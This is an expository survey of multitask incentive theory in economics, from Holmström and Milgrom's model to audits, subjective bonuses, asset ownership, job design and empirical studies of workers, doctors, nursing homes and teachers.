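The accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie published the joint gain behind this formula in 1994, in a paper on what they called the congruity of performance measures. A measure is congruent if g is proportional to p. Budde later split their result into the two factors above. The left-hand factor depends only on distortion, and the right-hand factor depends on noise.

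This lets a principal compare measures with different faults. In the manipulation example, the distorted measure had no noise and delivered half of the first best. A noisy measure of task 1 alone would also deliver half if rσ² were 1, and two-thirds if rσ² were 0.5. So an employer may gain by replacing an exact count with someone's rough judgement of the whole job, even though the employee will find it less predictable and may reasonably complain.

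The angle between p and g can mislead when tasks interact in cost. Budde keeps p = (1, 0) and g = (1, 1) but makes the tasks complements, so that effort on task 2 makes task 1 easier. The share of the first best that the distorted measure can deliver then rises from a half to three-quarters, because the ideal mixture of efforts now includes some of task 2 for task 1's sake. If the tasks are substitutes to the same degree, the share falls to a third. The comparison that matters is between the efforts a measure induces and the efforts the principal would choose, and costs affect both. Thiele (2007), in *Task-Specific Abilities in Multi-Task Agency Relations*, reaches a related conclusion about skills. People find different tasks easy, so the better of two measures for one employee may be the worse for another in the same job.

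### Adding a second measure

Feltham and Xie also allowed for several measures at once. Return to the manipulation example, where the original measure is e₁ + e₂, without noise, and suppose that an auditor can now observe manipulation with some error. The new measure is e₂ + ε, and rσ² = 1. With weights α₁ on the original measure and α₂ on the audit, the agent chooses:

e₁ = α₁ and e₂ = α₁ + α₂

The joint gain is α₁ − ½α₁² − ½(α₁ + α₂)² − ½α₂², where the last term is the risk premium. It is largest when α₁ = ⅔ and α₂ = −⅓, so the principal rewards the original measure more strongly than before and charges the agent for whatever the auditor finds. Real work rises from ½ to ⅔, manipulation falls from ½ to ⅓, and the joint gain rises from ¼ to ⅓.

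The audit helps because it responds to what is wrong with the other measure. It would be useless as the only basis for pay, since it doesn't respond to the work the principal values. It doesn't have to be accurate to help. If rσ² were 4 instead of 1, the joint gain would still rise, to about 0.28, and with a perfect audit the principal would reach the first best of ½. Holmström proved a similar result for one task in 1979. Under this *informativeness principle*, another signal is worth using whenever it carries extra information about what the agent did, however noisy it is.

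The principal leaves some manipulation in place because removing it, by setting α₂ = −α₁, would require a heavy charge based on a noisy audit, which would expose the agent to a lot of risk. The best contract that removes all manipulation has weights of ½ and −½ and a joint gain of ¼, which is no better than having no auditor. Thiele shows more generally that a principal with enough suitable measures can combine them so that the agent divides effort exactly as in the first best, but that doing so is efficient only if the same combination also happens to make the measures as precise as possible. A principal who uses her measures well will therefore usually tolerate some distortion that she could have removed.

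Extra measures also cost money to produce. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele compares a principal who invests in producing them herself with one who delegates this to a supervisor. He finds that delegation is better when the principal's existing free measure is sufficiently distorted.

No combination of measures can reward work that affects none of them. If encouraging curiosity doesn't change the score on any available test, the curiosity entry in g is zero for each test and for any weighted sum of them. A school can add tests in ten more subjects without giving teachers any reason to encourage curiosity. If curiosity is essential and competes with the tested subjects for time, the added tests don't weaken Holmström and Milgrom's case for a fixed wage.

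### Subjective bonuses

People can often recognize good work they couldn't have defined in advance. A supervisor may know that a salesperson misled a customer, or that an engineer spent a week helping a colleague, although neither fact appears in any figure a court could check. An employer can promise a bonus based on such judgements, but the promise isn't legally enforceable, and once the work is done the employer would save money by declaring it disappointing.

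In the model of Baker and colleagues, the firm keeps its promise to pay a bonus because workers would never believe it again if it broke that promise once. It therefore pays as long as the bonus is smaller than the present value of the profit it would lose by being distrusted. The largest bonus it can credibly promise is smaller when it gives less weight to the future. In one of their numerical examples, a firm that discounts the future at 5% per period can credibly promise a worker the full value of a success, which brings about the first best. At 7% the largest credible bonus is 89% of that value, and at 10% no subjective bonus is credible.

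A better objective measure can make matters worse here. Take the same example with a discount rate of 8%. A subjective bonus alone would bring 91% of the first-best joint gain (before subtracting what the worker could earn elsewhere). Suppose someone then invents an objective measure that could bring 52% by itself. If the firm breaks its word, it no longer has to shut down, because it can hire workers on the objective contract instead. Losing workers' trust now hurts the firm so little that they won't believe any promise of a subjective bonus, and the joint gain drops from 91% to 52%. The firm would be better off if the new measure did not exist, but it can't convincingly promise never to use it.

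The opposite happens when the objective measure is so distorted that a contract based on it alone would lose money. A firm that failed to pay a promised subjective bonus could not then switch profitably to such a contract. Adding a small objective bonus makes the relationship a little more profitable, so the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise and can promise a larger subjective bonus. Baker and colleagues find cases, at a discount rate of 9%, where neither kind of bonus is workable alone but the two together are.

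Baker and colleagues see this combination at Lincoln Electric, an American maker of arc-welding equipment. About half of a worker's pay came from piece rates and the rest from a year-end bonus based on supervisors' ratings of dependability, quality, output, and ideas and cooperation. Productivity was more than twice the industry average. The case fits the model well, but they chose it as an illustration, and one unusually successful firm can't show how much the bonus contributed. They interpret events at IBM in the early 1990s as the reverse case, in which employees stopped believing in the company's unwritten promise of lifetime employment as its prospects worsened.

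A supervisor can also use judgement to correct an objective measure instead of replacing it. If she can tell afterwards that a high count came from easy jobs, she can pay less per job. In the model, a perfect correction removes all the distortion if the firm is patient enough to honour it. The firm is most tempted to break its promise after days when effort barely moved the measure, because a fair piece rate would be highest on those days.

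Supervisors have biases too, and workers may learn what pleases them. Baker and colleagues extend the model to supervisors who judge imperfectly and find that the firm should rely less on subjective bonuses and more on objective ones. Subjective bonuses work best in a firm with a long future, a reputation it wants to keep, and supervisors who see the work closely.

### Hiding which task will be rewarded

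If an examiner announces the questions in advance, candidates will learn little beyond the answers. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that civil service candidates should not know which parts of a subject the test would cover, so that they would have to learn all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when an employer should do something similar.

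Their agent has two tasks, and the principal can measure both. One task is easier than the other, but only the agent knows which. The tasks are otherwise perfect substitutes for the agent. The principal wants him to balance them, but if she announces equal rewards, he does only the easy one. Paying more for the hard task would solve the problem if she knew which it was. Offering a choice of two contracts, one for each kind of agent, doesn't help, because an agent who finds task 1 easy will pick the contract that pays more for task 1. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of openly stated linear contracts can make both kinds of agent work on both tasks.

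Suppose instead that the principal promises to toss a coin after the work is done and to pay for only one of the tasks. An agent who has neglected one of them now faces a gamble. Someone who dislikes risk can reduce it by doing some of both, much as a student covers the whole syllabus. If the hard task costs λ times as much at the margin as the easy one, and the agent does some of each, the difference in effort between them is:

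ln λ / (rα)

With λ = 1.1 and both r and α equal to 1, the agent puts 0.28 units of effort into the easy task and 0.18 into the hard one. A more cautious agent, with r = 4, chooses 0.24 and 0.22. But if r is 1 and the hard task is 60% costlier, the agent abandons the hard task and accepts the gamble.

The coin toss imposes risk, and the principal has to pay the agent for bearing it. Ederer and colleagues show that some openly stated contract is better whenever any of the following holds:

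- The principal knows which task the agent finds easier.
- The agent finds both tasks equally easy, and the errors in the two measures are not perfectly correlated.
- The agent doesn't dislike risk enough to work on both tasks under the coin toss.
- The principal's desire for balance is no stronger than the agent's preference for one task over the other.

If the principal cares enough about balance, hiding the weights beats any openly stated contract when the agent's secret preference is slight. The same is true when the agent is very averse to risk and the measures have little noise, or when the errors in the two measures are small or move closely together. These comparisons cover contracts that are linear once the coin has landed. A complicated nonlinear contract could in principle do better than the coin toss, though employees would find it much harder to understand.

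Hiding the weights works only for tasks the principal can measure. It can save money, since an examiner who can afford to mark only a few topics can still make students prepare for all of them. But if a school has no way to assess curiosity, teachers have no reason to fear that this year's assessment will cover it, so hiding the weights will not lead them to encourage it.

### Whether new measures bring new gaming

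A new measure can still help even if people learn to game it as they gamed the last one, which critics of performance pay often predict. In the audit example, suppose that the agent can spend effort e₃ on hiding manipulation from the auditor, at a cost of e₃²/2, so that the audit records e₂ − e₃ + ε. The agent will hide some manipulation, because the contract cuts pay for what the auditor finds. This affects the best contract exactly as if rσ² had risen from 1 to 2. The principal should shrink the weights to 0.6 and −0.2, and the joint gain is then 0.30, compared with ⅓ if nobody hid anything and ¼ without an auditor.

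If the principal knows about the new form of gaming and can choose the weights, an extra measure that costs nothing can't leave her worse off, since she could always give it a weight of zero. The objection is stronger when she doesn't know. If she keeps the original weights of ⅔ and −⅓, unaware that the agent can hide anything, the joint gain is about 0.28, so the audit is still worth having. But if one unit of effort spent hiding removes more than about 1.2 units from the audit's findings, she would do better without the audit. New measures are therefore riskiest where the people being measured understand the measure much better than the people who designed it, which is probably common.

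The principal may also be unable to give a measure a weight of zero. Bonuses like Lincoln Electric's depend on trust, and a good objective measure can undermine that trust merely by being available. Career incentives can also reward employees for doing well on a measure that the contract ignores. In Kaarbøe and Olsen's model, a principal sometimes gains by committing to promote people only on the official record and ignore everything else she knows about them. She will then sometimes promote the wrong person, but employees have less reason to spend time making a good impression in ways that don't benefit her.

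A distorted measure can be useful, however, when something else pulls the agent the opposite way. If hopes of promotion already lead employees to concentrate on quality, Kaarbøe and Olsen find that paying them on a measure that favours quantity may serve the principal better than paying them on one that reflects her goals exactly. Employees' own preferences can have the same effect. Chaigneau (2026) shows that a firm does best to hire managers who care more than it does about the goals it measures badly. It can then reward the well-measured goals strongly and rely on the managers' preferences to protect the others. He suggests this is why some companies committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals, yet tie very little of their pay to them.

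## The case for redesigning the job: ownership, restrictions and separate tasks

A school that wants both arithmetic and curiosity can ask different teachers for each. Weakening rewards or improving measures leaves the job itself unchanged, but an employer often has some say over who does which tasks, who owns the equipment, and what else a worker may do during the day. Holmström and Milgrom analyzed these choices in the second half of their 1991 paper. They kept the home contractor example's assumptions that an hour is equally tiring on any task and that the worker is content to work t̄ hours without a bonus.

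### Who owns the asset

Suppose a truck driver divides attention between making deliveries, t₁, and looking after the truck, t₂. Deliveries bring in B(t₁) now, and the firm can measure them with some noise. Care adds V(t₂) to the truck's value, but nobody can measure that increase well because assets are hard to value. The truck's owner gains or loses when its value changes, whether through luck or the driver's care.

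If the firm owns the truck, the driver is in the same position as the home contractor, and any reward for deliveries leads the driver to neglect the truck. As long as a normal day divided between the two tasks is worth more than any amount of work on one alone, the best contract is a fixed wage.

A driver who owns the truck has the opposite bias. She keeps whatever value her care preserves, so without a reward for deliveries she would spend all her time caring for the truck. The contract therefore has to reward deliveries strongly. Under Proposition 2 of the paper, employees should get fixed wages and independent contractors should get strong incentives, even when they do the same work.

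For example, let B = 2√t₁ and V = 2√t₂, and let total time T cost the driver ½(T − 1)², so that t̄ = 1. The measure of deliveries is t₁ plus noise. An employee on a fixed wage spends half a unit of time on each task, for a joint gain of 2.83. In the first best, the driver works twice as long and the joint gain is 3.5. An owner-driver with α = 1 would choose that amount of work, but she bears the risk in both the delivery measure and the truck's value. Suppose rσ² is 0.5 for each. The best α is then 0.95 and the joint gain is 3.01, which is more than 2.83, so she should own the truck. If rσ² is 1 for each, the best α is 0.92 and the joint gain is only 2.55, so the firm should own it. The best α hardly falls because she would stop making deliveries if α were below about 0.75.

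Employment is therefore better when workers are cautious, the asset's value is volatile or output is hard to measure. Oliver Williamson had observed that strong incentives are more common in markets than inside firms. Holmström and Milgrom could explain this without relying on investments tailored to one trading partner, which the leading theories of ownership at the time emphasized. If the cost of effort is more general, the employee's α need not be zero, but it is still lower than the contractor's.

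### Sales forces, franchises and trucks

Holmström and Milgrom cited two studies of the electronic components industry by Erin Anderson, one of them with David Schmittlein. Firms there sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of whether a firm used its own employees was how hard it seemed to measure each salesperson's sales. Most variables that rival theories emphasize, such as firm-specific training, had no significant effect. Firms also relied more on employees where work other than selling, such as promoting new products, was important. According to Holmström, the representatives earned only commission and could sell other manufacturers' goods, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not.

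This matches Proposition 2 well if salespeople also build customer goodwill that nobody measures. But the studies came before the model, so their findings didn't test a prediction that could have failed.

Fast food shows the same contrast in pay. McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants when Holmström and Milgrom were writing, and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales, so they kept at least 90% of any extra sales revenue. Company-owned restaurants were otherwise very similar, but their managers typically had no explicit incentive based on sales or profit.

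Weaker incentives for those managers seem to have raised their staff's pay. Krueger (1991), in *Ownership, Agency, and Wages*, estimated that company-owned restaurants paid assistant and shift managers 9% more than franchised ones did, and full-time crew 2% more. He expected a difference because managers of company-owned restaurants have less reason to supervise their staff closely, and higher pay can partly substitute for supervision.

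Trucking offers a better test, because a new technology changed what firms could measure. Long-haul drivers can wear out a truck by driving too fast so that they can take longer breaks. From the late 1980s, on-board computers began to record speed, acceleration and engine use. If drivers own their trucks mainly because ownership gives them a reason to drive carefully, computers that reveal careless driving should make driver ownership less common. Baker and Hubbard, in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership*, tested this with American census surveys. The share of tractor-trailers driven by their owners fell from 14.6% in 1987 to 10.1% in 1992. That fall could have had many causes, so they compared groups of trucks, sorted by state, product, trailer type and distance. Driver ownership fell more in the groups that adopted more computers, particularly on long hauls. Trucks with computers also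 used less fuel, and the difference was larger for company drivers than for owner-drivers, who already had a reason to drive well.

The trucking results support the idea that ownership makes up for missing measures, but they don't fully fit Proposition 2. Baker and Hubbard think the main drawback of driver ownership is haggling over return loads rather than risk. They also report that long-distance drivers are generally paid by the mile or by a share of revenue, whether or not they own the truck, while under Proposition 2, employees should get a fixed wage.

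Better measurement can also favour contracting over employment. In Proposition 2, a more accurate measure of output makes contracting more attractive, whereas the computers measured care of the asset and so removed a reason for contracting. Some computers also helped dispatchers to coordinate their fleets. Baker and Hubbard's *Make Versus Buy in Trucking* studies shippers' choice between their own trucks and outside carriers from 1987 to 1997. It finds that the features that improved drivers' incentives led shippers to use their own trucks more, while the features that improved coordination led them to use outside carriers more.

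### Why a firm may ban a valuable activity

An employer can also ban activities that compete for a worker's time. Let t be the time the worker spends on the employer's task, which is worth p per unit to the employer and is measured with noise. The worker can also spend time tₖ on private activity k, such as personal phone calls or a side business. This activity is worth vₖ(tₖ) to the worker and nothing to the employer, and each extra hour on it is worth less than the last. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the employer can ban an activity but can't limit the time spent on it. They point out that many offices forbid personal calls, which is easier to enforce than limiting them to 2% of working hours.

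The worker stops working when another hour would cost as much effort as it earns, and divides the time so that the last hour on each activity is worth what an hour of the principal's task pays:

C′(total time) = α and vₖ′(tₖ) = α

The worker's total time and the time spent on each permitted activity depend only on α. So if the principal bans activity k, all the time the worker spent on it goes to her task. The worker loses vₖ(tₖ) and the principal gains p·tₖ. She would have to raise the salary by the full amount of the worker's loss, so she should permit the activity only if its average value per hour, vₖ(tₖ)/tₖ, is at least p.

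Suppose an hour of the principal's task is worth $10 to her, and she pays the worker $3 for it. An hour of personal calls is worth $12 to the worker, and further calls are worth nothing. Successive hours of a side business are worth $14, $9, $5, $4 and $2. The principal should allow the calls, because the worker would spend only one hour on them and gain $12 from time worth $10 to her. But she should ban the side business, because the worker would spend four hours on it, each worth more than the $3 pay, and gain $32 from time worth $40 to her.

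The side business is worth more than the calls, however long the worker spends on each. The employer bans it because the worker would be tempted to continue long after the most valuable hour. If she could limit it to one hour, she and the worker would together be $4 better off than under a ban.

The ban also becomes unnecessary if the reward is strong enough. At $6 an hour, the worker would spend only two hours on the side business, gaining $23 from time worth $20 to the principal. Under Proposition 3, raising α never adds to the list of banned activities and may shorten it. If the principal could measure the work perfectly and set α equal to p, she would have no reason to ban anything, because each hour spent elsewhere would already reduce the worker's pay by the full value of that hour to her.

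Proposition 4 adds the choice of α. Let R be the extra time the worker gives to the principal's task when α rises by one unit. The best incentive strength is:

α = p / (1 + rσ²/R)

A noisier measure lowers the best α, and a lower α makes more bans worthwhile. The bans then reduce R, because a worker barred from other activities has less time to shift from them to the principal's task when its reward rises. A lower R reduces the best α further. If rσ² is 1, for example, the best α is two-thirds of p when R is 2 but half of p when R is 1. Jobs with stricter rules therefore tend to have weaker rewards.

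For this reason, Holmström and Milgrom expected employers to allow salespeople on commission more personal business than officials on fixed pay, and to rely more on performance pay for people who work at home. They offered only casual observation as evidence for the second prediction. They also suggested another explanation of Anderson's results, that when sales are hard to measure, a firm may employ its salespeople mainly so it can stop them from selling other manufacturers' products.

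Holmström regards many bureaucratic rules as part of the solution to incentive problems rather than a defect of organizations. That is plausible for rules that keep people from neglecting work nobody can measure. But the model doesn't justify any particular rule, and a firm that has become better at measuring performance may still have restrictions it no longer needs.

### Which tasks belong together

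Propositions 5 to 7 concern two identical workers and many small tasks, each with its own performance measure. The principal can give any task to either worker or to both.

Under Proposition 5, an employer should never reward two workers for the same task. Suppose two teachers share responsibility for reading and for arithmetic. A flu outbreak that disrupts the arithmetic exam then affects both teachers' pay, and the school has to compensate both for the risk. If one teacher takes over all the reading and the other all the arithmetic, each can work the same hours as before for the same reward per hour, but only one salary depends on each exam. Holmström sees this as one possible reason for the common rule that each task should have one person in charge. He thinks it is also a reason not to rotate jobs when results arrive late, since a worker's pay would then depend on what the successor did.

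How the principal divides tasks between two workers also matters. A worker who can move time freely between tasks will neglect any task that pays less per hour than the others, so the rewards for all of one worker's tasks have to match. One badly measured task therefore forces the principal to weaken the rewards for the rest. According to Propositions 6 and 7, she should give the tasks that are hardest to measure to one worker, with weak rewards and a lighter workload, and the tasks that are easiest to measure to the other, with strong rewards and more work. Difficulty here means the amount of noise in the measure relative to the time the task takes, so a long task with a noisy measure can still count as easy to measure.

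Here is an example with four tasks. Attention t to any of them is worth 2√t, and each worker's total time T costs ½(T − 1)², as for the truck driver. Two of the tasks have perfect measures. The other two have noisy ones, with rσ² = 1 for each. The table compares three ways of assigning them:

| Assignment | Incentive strength α | Total time per worker | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both workers share all four tasks | 0.40 each | 1.40 each | 6.21 |
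| Each worker has one easy and one hard task | 0.57 each | 1.57 each | 6.44 |
| One has both easy tasks, the other both hard ones | 1.00 and 0.40 | 2.00 and 1.40 | 6.61 |

The first best has a joint gain of 7.00. Sharing does worst because the noise in each hard task affects two people's pay. Mixed jobs avoid this, but the hard task in each job limits the reward for the easy one. If the principal gives the easy and hard tasks to different workers, she can reward the easy tasks at full strength without drawing effort away from the hard ones. The advantage of separate jobs grows as measurement of the hard tasks gets worse. If nobody can measure the hard tasks, mixed jobs require fixed wages for both workers and the joint gain is 5.66, compared with 6.33 for separate jobs.

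Even identical workers should have unequal workloads if one of them has all the tasks that are hard to measure. Suppose their workloads and rewards start out equal. Moving a little work from the worker with the hard-to-measure tasks to the other leaves the total cost of effort almost unchanged, but it lets the principal lower the rewards that depend on noisy measures and raise those that depend on accurate ones, which reduces the total risk premium.

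Holmström and Milgrom listed several reasons for caution about these results:

- Often the principal can't separate the tasks. Someone who makes shirts decides how fast to sew and how carefully to sew at the same moment, so nobody else can take over the care.
- Real tasks aren't small. If giving one worker all the hard tasks would leave the workloads very uneven, the extra cost of effort may outweigh the saving in risk.
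- The model assumes that errors in different measures are unrelated. When the same bad luck affects two tasks, giving them to different workers spreads the risk, and the principal can compare the two results to see how much was luck.
- The model leaves out tasks that make each other easier, which may belong with one worker however well she can measure them.

The first of these seems the most serious, because many of the standard examples concern the quantity and quality of the same piece of work. Teaching is an intermediate case. The economist Derek Neal has used the multitask model to argue for more specialized teachers, and Holmström thinks that those responsible for social and other soft skills should not be held accountable for narrow test results. But even if a school separates arithmetic lessons from discussion classes, the arithmetic teacher can still discourage questions.

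### When mixed jobs are better

Separation can also fail when one measure covers several tasks. Corts (2007), in *Teams versus individual accountability*, gives the example of a firm that sells equipment to two customers. The firm can see the sales to each customer, but not how much of them comes from selling and how much from customer care. If each salesperson looks after one customer, the firm has only one measure with which to reward two tasks, and will probably reward one of them too strongly. If one person instead sells to both customers and the other provides care to both, the firm can pay each person a different rate on each customer's sales, and so adjust the reward for every task separately. But each person's pay then depends on two noisy measures.

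Corts models this with four tasks, each worth 1 per unit of effort. Effort e on a task costs e²/2, and the two measures are:

x₁ = e₁ + γe₂ + ε₁ and x₂ = e₃ + γe₄ + ε₂

The further γ rises above 1, the more each measure exaggerates one of its two tasks. If γ is 2 and the workers don't mind risk, individual accountability (each worker does both of the tasks that one measure covers) produces a joint gain of 1.8, and teams produce the first best of 2. But if γ is 2 and rσ² is 1 for both measures, individual accountability is better, producing 1.5 compared with 1.3 for teams.

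Suppose x₁ is perfectly accurate and x₂ is too noisy to be useful. Holmström and Milgrom's rule would give the two well-measured tasks to one worker and the two poorly measured tasks to the other. In Corts's model this yields 0.9, while giving each worker one task of each kind yields 1.0. For γ = 2, this reversal is certain only when the second measure is very poor, with rσ² above about 12. Between 1 and 12, the original rule is still better.

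Corts gives two reasons for the difference. First, workers in his model make no effort without an incentive, so someone on a fixed wage with only unmeasurable tasks does nothing, and the firm loses little by dividing those tasks among other workers. Second, a specialist in the well-measured tasks still divides effort badly between them, because one measure covers both tasks.

In this four-task model, working on one task doesn't make another more tiring, so rewarding measured work never draws effort away from unmeasured work. That removes the main reason for separating the two kinds of work, and it seems at least as important as the differences Corts names.

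Holmström and Milgrom said that assuming a separate measure for each task loses no generality, because one can always redefine the tasks to fit. Corts shows that this works only if there are as many measures as tasks and each measure adds information that the others don't provide. A principal therefore has to check whether people will do the unmeasured work on a fixed wage, and whether she can tell the measured tasks apart using her good measures, before she groups tasks by how well she can measure them.

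Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2010) studied firms that can promise bonuses but cannot guarantee them with an enforceable contract. Making a team jointly responsible for the work again reduces the multitask problem, but it can make the promises harder to believe. They find that firms should choose teams if damage to their reputation would hurt them a lot, and should otherwise hold each worker responsible for a separate job.

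Specialization may also make people worse at the work itself, an effect that all these models leave out. Fryer (2018), in *The “Pupil” Factory*, describes a randomized experiment in 46 elementary schools in Houston, Texas. Starting in 2013, the treatment schools changed their timetables so that teachers taught only the subjects they seemed best at, judging by their pupils' past progress and principals' observations. Achievement in maths and reading fell by 0.11 standard deviations a year relative to the other schools. After two years, pupils with specialized teachers were about a month behind, according to *Teacher Specialization and Production of Human Capital* (2016), NBER's summary of the working paper. Fryer argues that less effective teaching outweighed the benefit of matching teachers to their best subjects.

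The Houston schools divided the work by subject rather than by how easy it was to measure, so the experiment doesn't test Holmström and Milgrom's rule. But it suggests that a school considering Neal's proposal should expect some loss from splitting each pupil's teaching among more teachers, and should ask whether better incentives would outweigh that loss.

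## Does paying for measured work reduce unmeasured work in people?

Weak incentives, better measures and redesigned jobs all have drawbacks, so they are worth using only if people neglect unrewarded work when an employer rewards other work. In the model, they may or may not, depending on whether extra effort on one task makes effort on the other harder (substitutes) or easier (complements). Only evidence can show which is more common in real jobs.

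Good evidence is hard to collect because a researcher has to observe work that the employer doesn't. She also has to know how much of that work people would have done without the reward, ideally from a comparison group chosen at random. The workers shouldn't expect anyone to check the unrewarded work, since fear of being caught neglecting it is also an incentive.

The best-known cases meet none of these conditions. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo $185 million because employees with demanding sales targets had opened accounts, possibly as many as two million, that customers had not asked for. The altered test papers in Atlanta, which Holmström discussed in his Nobel lecture, are a similar case. Both cases show that people will game a measure on a large scale when enough depends on it, but not how common this is. Reporters and investigators look where something seems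 to have gone wrong, and nobody counts the banks with similar targets whose staff stayed honest. Investigators chose the Atlanta schools because erasures on their answer sheets looked suspicious, so the share of those schools that had cheated can't be used to estimate how common cheating is in schools generally.

To estimate how common cheating is, researchers must also search ordinary schools. *Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) cites work by the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, who estimated that 4–5% of elementary school teachers in Chicago helped their pupils cheat, and that cheating increased after high-stakes testing began. But even with a reliable rate of cheating, we would know little about honest teachers who change how they spend their time, the critics' main concern.

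### Factory workers and secret inspectors

An experiment in Chinese factories is probably the closest match to the model. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) describes nine sessions in five factories in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012. The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packing alarms or fitting parts into clocks. Managers counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5% of the products and kept no record of who had made them, so a careless worker ran almost no risk. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every product and recorded who had made it. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment.

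Each session began with a period of ordinary work. Then, typically for one day, a randomly chosen half of the workers could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target, while the others received a letter encouraging them to work hard. The next day the groups swapped. The targets averaged 24% above ordinary output, and in one session the bonus added about 40% to a worker's daily pay.

The bonus raised output by 16% compared with the letter. The defect rate, which counts a worker's errors as a share of all the errors she could have made, averaged 0.9% during ordinary work, 1.2% with the letter and 1.6% with the bonus. When Hong and colleagues compared each worker's results under the bonus with her own results under the letter, they estimated a 72% increase in defects. That estimate needs some caution because a quarter of the hourly records contain no defects, so the researchers had to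 add a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms, though they report that the size of this number made little difference. The simple averages imply an increase of about a third, and that difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.06).

The bonus can be worthwhile even if it leads to more defects. Suppose each unit gives a worker one chance to make an error, and the bonus raises her output from 100 units to 116, with about 0.7 more defects. Ignoring the cost of the bonus, a defect would have to cost the factory about 25 times the value of a unit to cancel the gain. With five chances for error in each unit, it would have to cost about five times the value of a unit. A defect that costly seems unlikely in an alarm clock but quite possible in a car's brakes.

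Most of the effect came from the three factories that paid a fixed hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29% and the defect rate by 97%. In the two factories that already paid piece rates, output rose by less than 4%, and the change in defects was not statistically significant. The published version, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018), also includes this qualification.

The researchers had derived such a difference from a version of Holmström and Milgrom's model. If the marginal cost of effort climbs more and more steeply, workers who already earn a piece rate have less room to speed up, so a further reward changes their behaviour less. Piece rates may still have reduced quality. The workers may have become less careful years earlier, when the factory first paid them by the piece, and an experiment that adds a second reward can't detect that.

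### Doctors and nursing homes

The British National Health Service provided a much larger test in 2004, when it began to base up to a quarter of family doctors' income on targets for the care of patients with certain long-term conditions. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, followed 148 English practices using the electronic records of about 650,000 patients. They chose 23 kinds of care that the scheme paid for, such as recording the blood pressure of patients with diabetes, and 19 that it didn't, such as checking the cholesterol of patients with high blood pressure. For each kind, they projected the trend of the three years to early 2003 and compared the projection with what doctors later did.

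In the first year of the scheme, 22 of the 23 kinds of paid care rose above their trends, while unpaid care as a whole stayed on trend. By the third year, unpaid care had fallen below its trend. Unpaid tests and other measurements were 5.6% below the projected level, and the shortfall was statistically significant for seven of the nine kinds. The effect on unpaid prescribing was smaller and more mixed.

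*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme on quality* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies of the scheme, some of which examined what happened when the government later stopped paying for certain kinds of care. The table gives the review's median changes, in percentage points above or below the earlier trend. All the figures for unpaid care come from Doran's data.

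| Type of care | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Paid care | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Unpaid care: simple checks and tests | +0.3 | −4.3 |
| Unpaid care: treatments and vaccinations | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Care for which payment stopped | −10.7 | −12.8 |

Unpaid care continued to improve throughout, but more slowly than before. For example, the share of patients with narrowed arteries in their limbs who had a cholesterol test on record rose from 37% in the year before the scheme to 54% in its third year, compared with the 64% projected from the earlier trend. The ten-point gap may reflect neglect, or doctors might not have kept up their earlier pace even without the scheme. Doran and colleagues had no practices outside the scheme to compare, because it began everywhere at once. Some of the projections were probably too optimistic, since six of the 23 kinds of paid care were also significantly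 below theirs by the third year. However, unpaid care fell further behind than paid care did, and over-optimistic projections would not obviously produce that difference.

If strong rewards draw effort away from other work, weakening them should bring some of that effort back. Dumont, Fortin and colleagues (2008), in *Physicians' Multitasking and Incentives*, studied such a change among specialist doctors in Quebec. Most of them had earned a fee for each service until 1999, when the provincial government offered a mixed contract that combined a fixed daily payment with fees averaging 41% of the old ones. The researchers took the number of services from billing records and hours of work from a survey by the doctors' professional college. The college had no say over pay, so the doctors had little reason to exaggerate their hours.

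Doctors who switched to the mixed contract provided 6% fewer billable services than before and spent nearly 4% longer on each. They also spent about 8% more time on teaching and administration, which the fee system had not paid for. Longer appointments may mean better care, although Dumont and colleagues had no data on patients' health.

This is roughly what the model predicts, but the new contract lowered the reward for seeing patients and, at the same time, added a daily payment that covered time spent on teaching and administration. The doctors also chose the new contract, by a unanimous vote in each hospital department that switched. Comparing each doctor with herself over time removes lasting differences between those who switched and those who didn't, but some departments may have switched because their members already planned to see fewer patients.

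A reward can also come from customers. The American government's Nursing Home Quality Initiative published certain quality scores, and customers began to choose homes partly by them. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes then improved on the published scores and got worse on others. She found no evidence that they had cut spending or other inputs related to quality, which suggests that they redirected their staff's attention instead.

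Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, found that nonprofit homes shifted their efforts just as much as for-profit ones, although charities might be expected to resist this pressure better. This casts some doubt on Chaigneau's proposal, made for company managers, to rely on people's own preferences to protect goals that nobody measures well. It isn't a direct test, though, because a nonprofit home's managers may care mainly about its reputation.

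### Teachers in Kenya and India

Holmström and Milgrom began with the example of teachers, and two randomized experiments have since tested how teachers respond when their pay depends on exam results. In western Kenya, a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 primary schools in 1998 and 1999, and Glewwe and colleagues compared these schools with 50 others. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth between 21% and 43% of a month's salary. They went to teachers at the schools with the best or most improved average results in government exams, and a missed exam counted as a very low score.

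By the second year, scores on the prize formula were 0.22 standard deviations higher in the prize schools. About two-thirds of the increase came from persuading more pupils to sit the exams and the rest from better results. On a separate exam unconnected with the prizes, the effect was close to zero. Teachers held more exam-preparation sessions, but they set no more homework and were still absent about a fifth of the time. After the prizes ended, the schools' advantage on the formula disappeared.

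These results don't show crowding out. Glewwe and colleagues point out that none of the broader outcomes they measured got worse, although their estimate for the separate exam is imprecise (95% confidence interval of about −0.14 to +0.11 standard deviations) and doesn't rule out a modest loss. The prizes seem to have led to extra effort that did pupils little good, without displacing much useful work. That is closer to Baker's model, in which a distorted measure leads people to do work that nobody wants, than to Holmström and Milgrom's.

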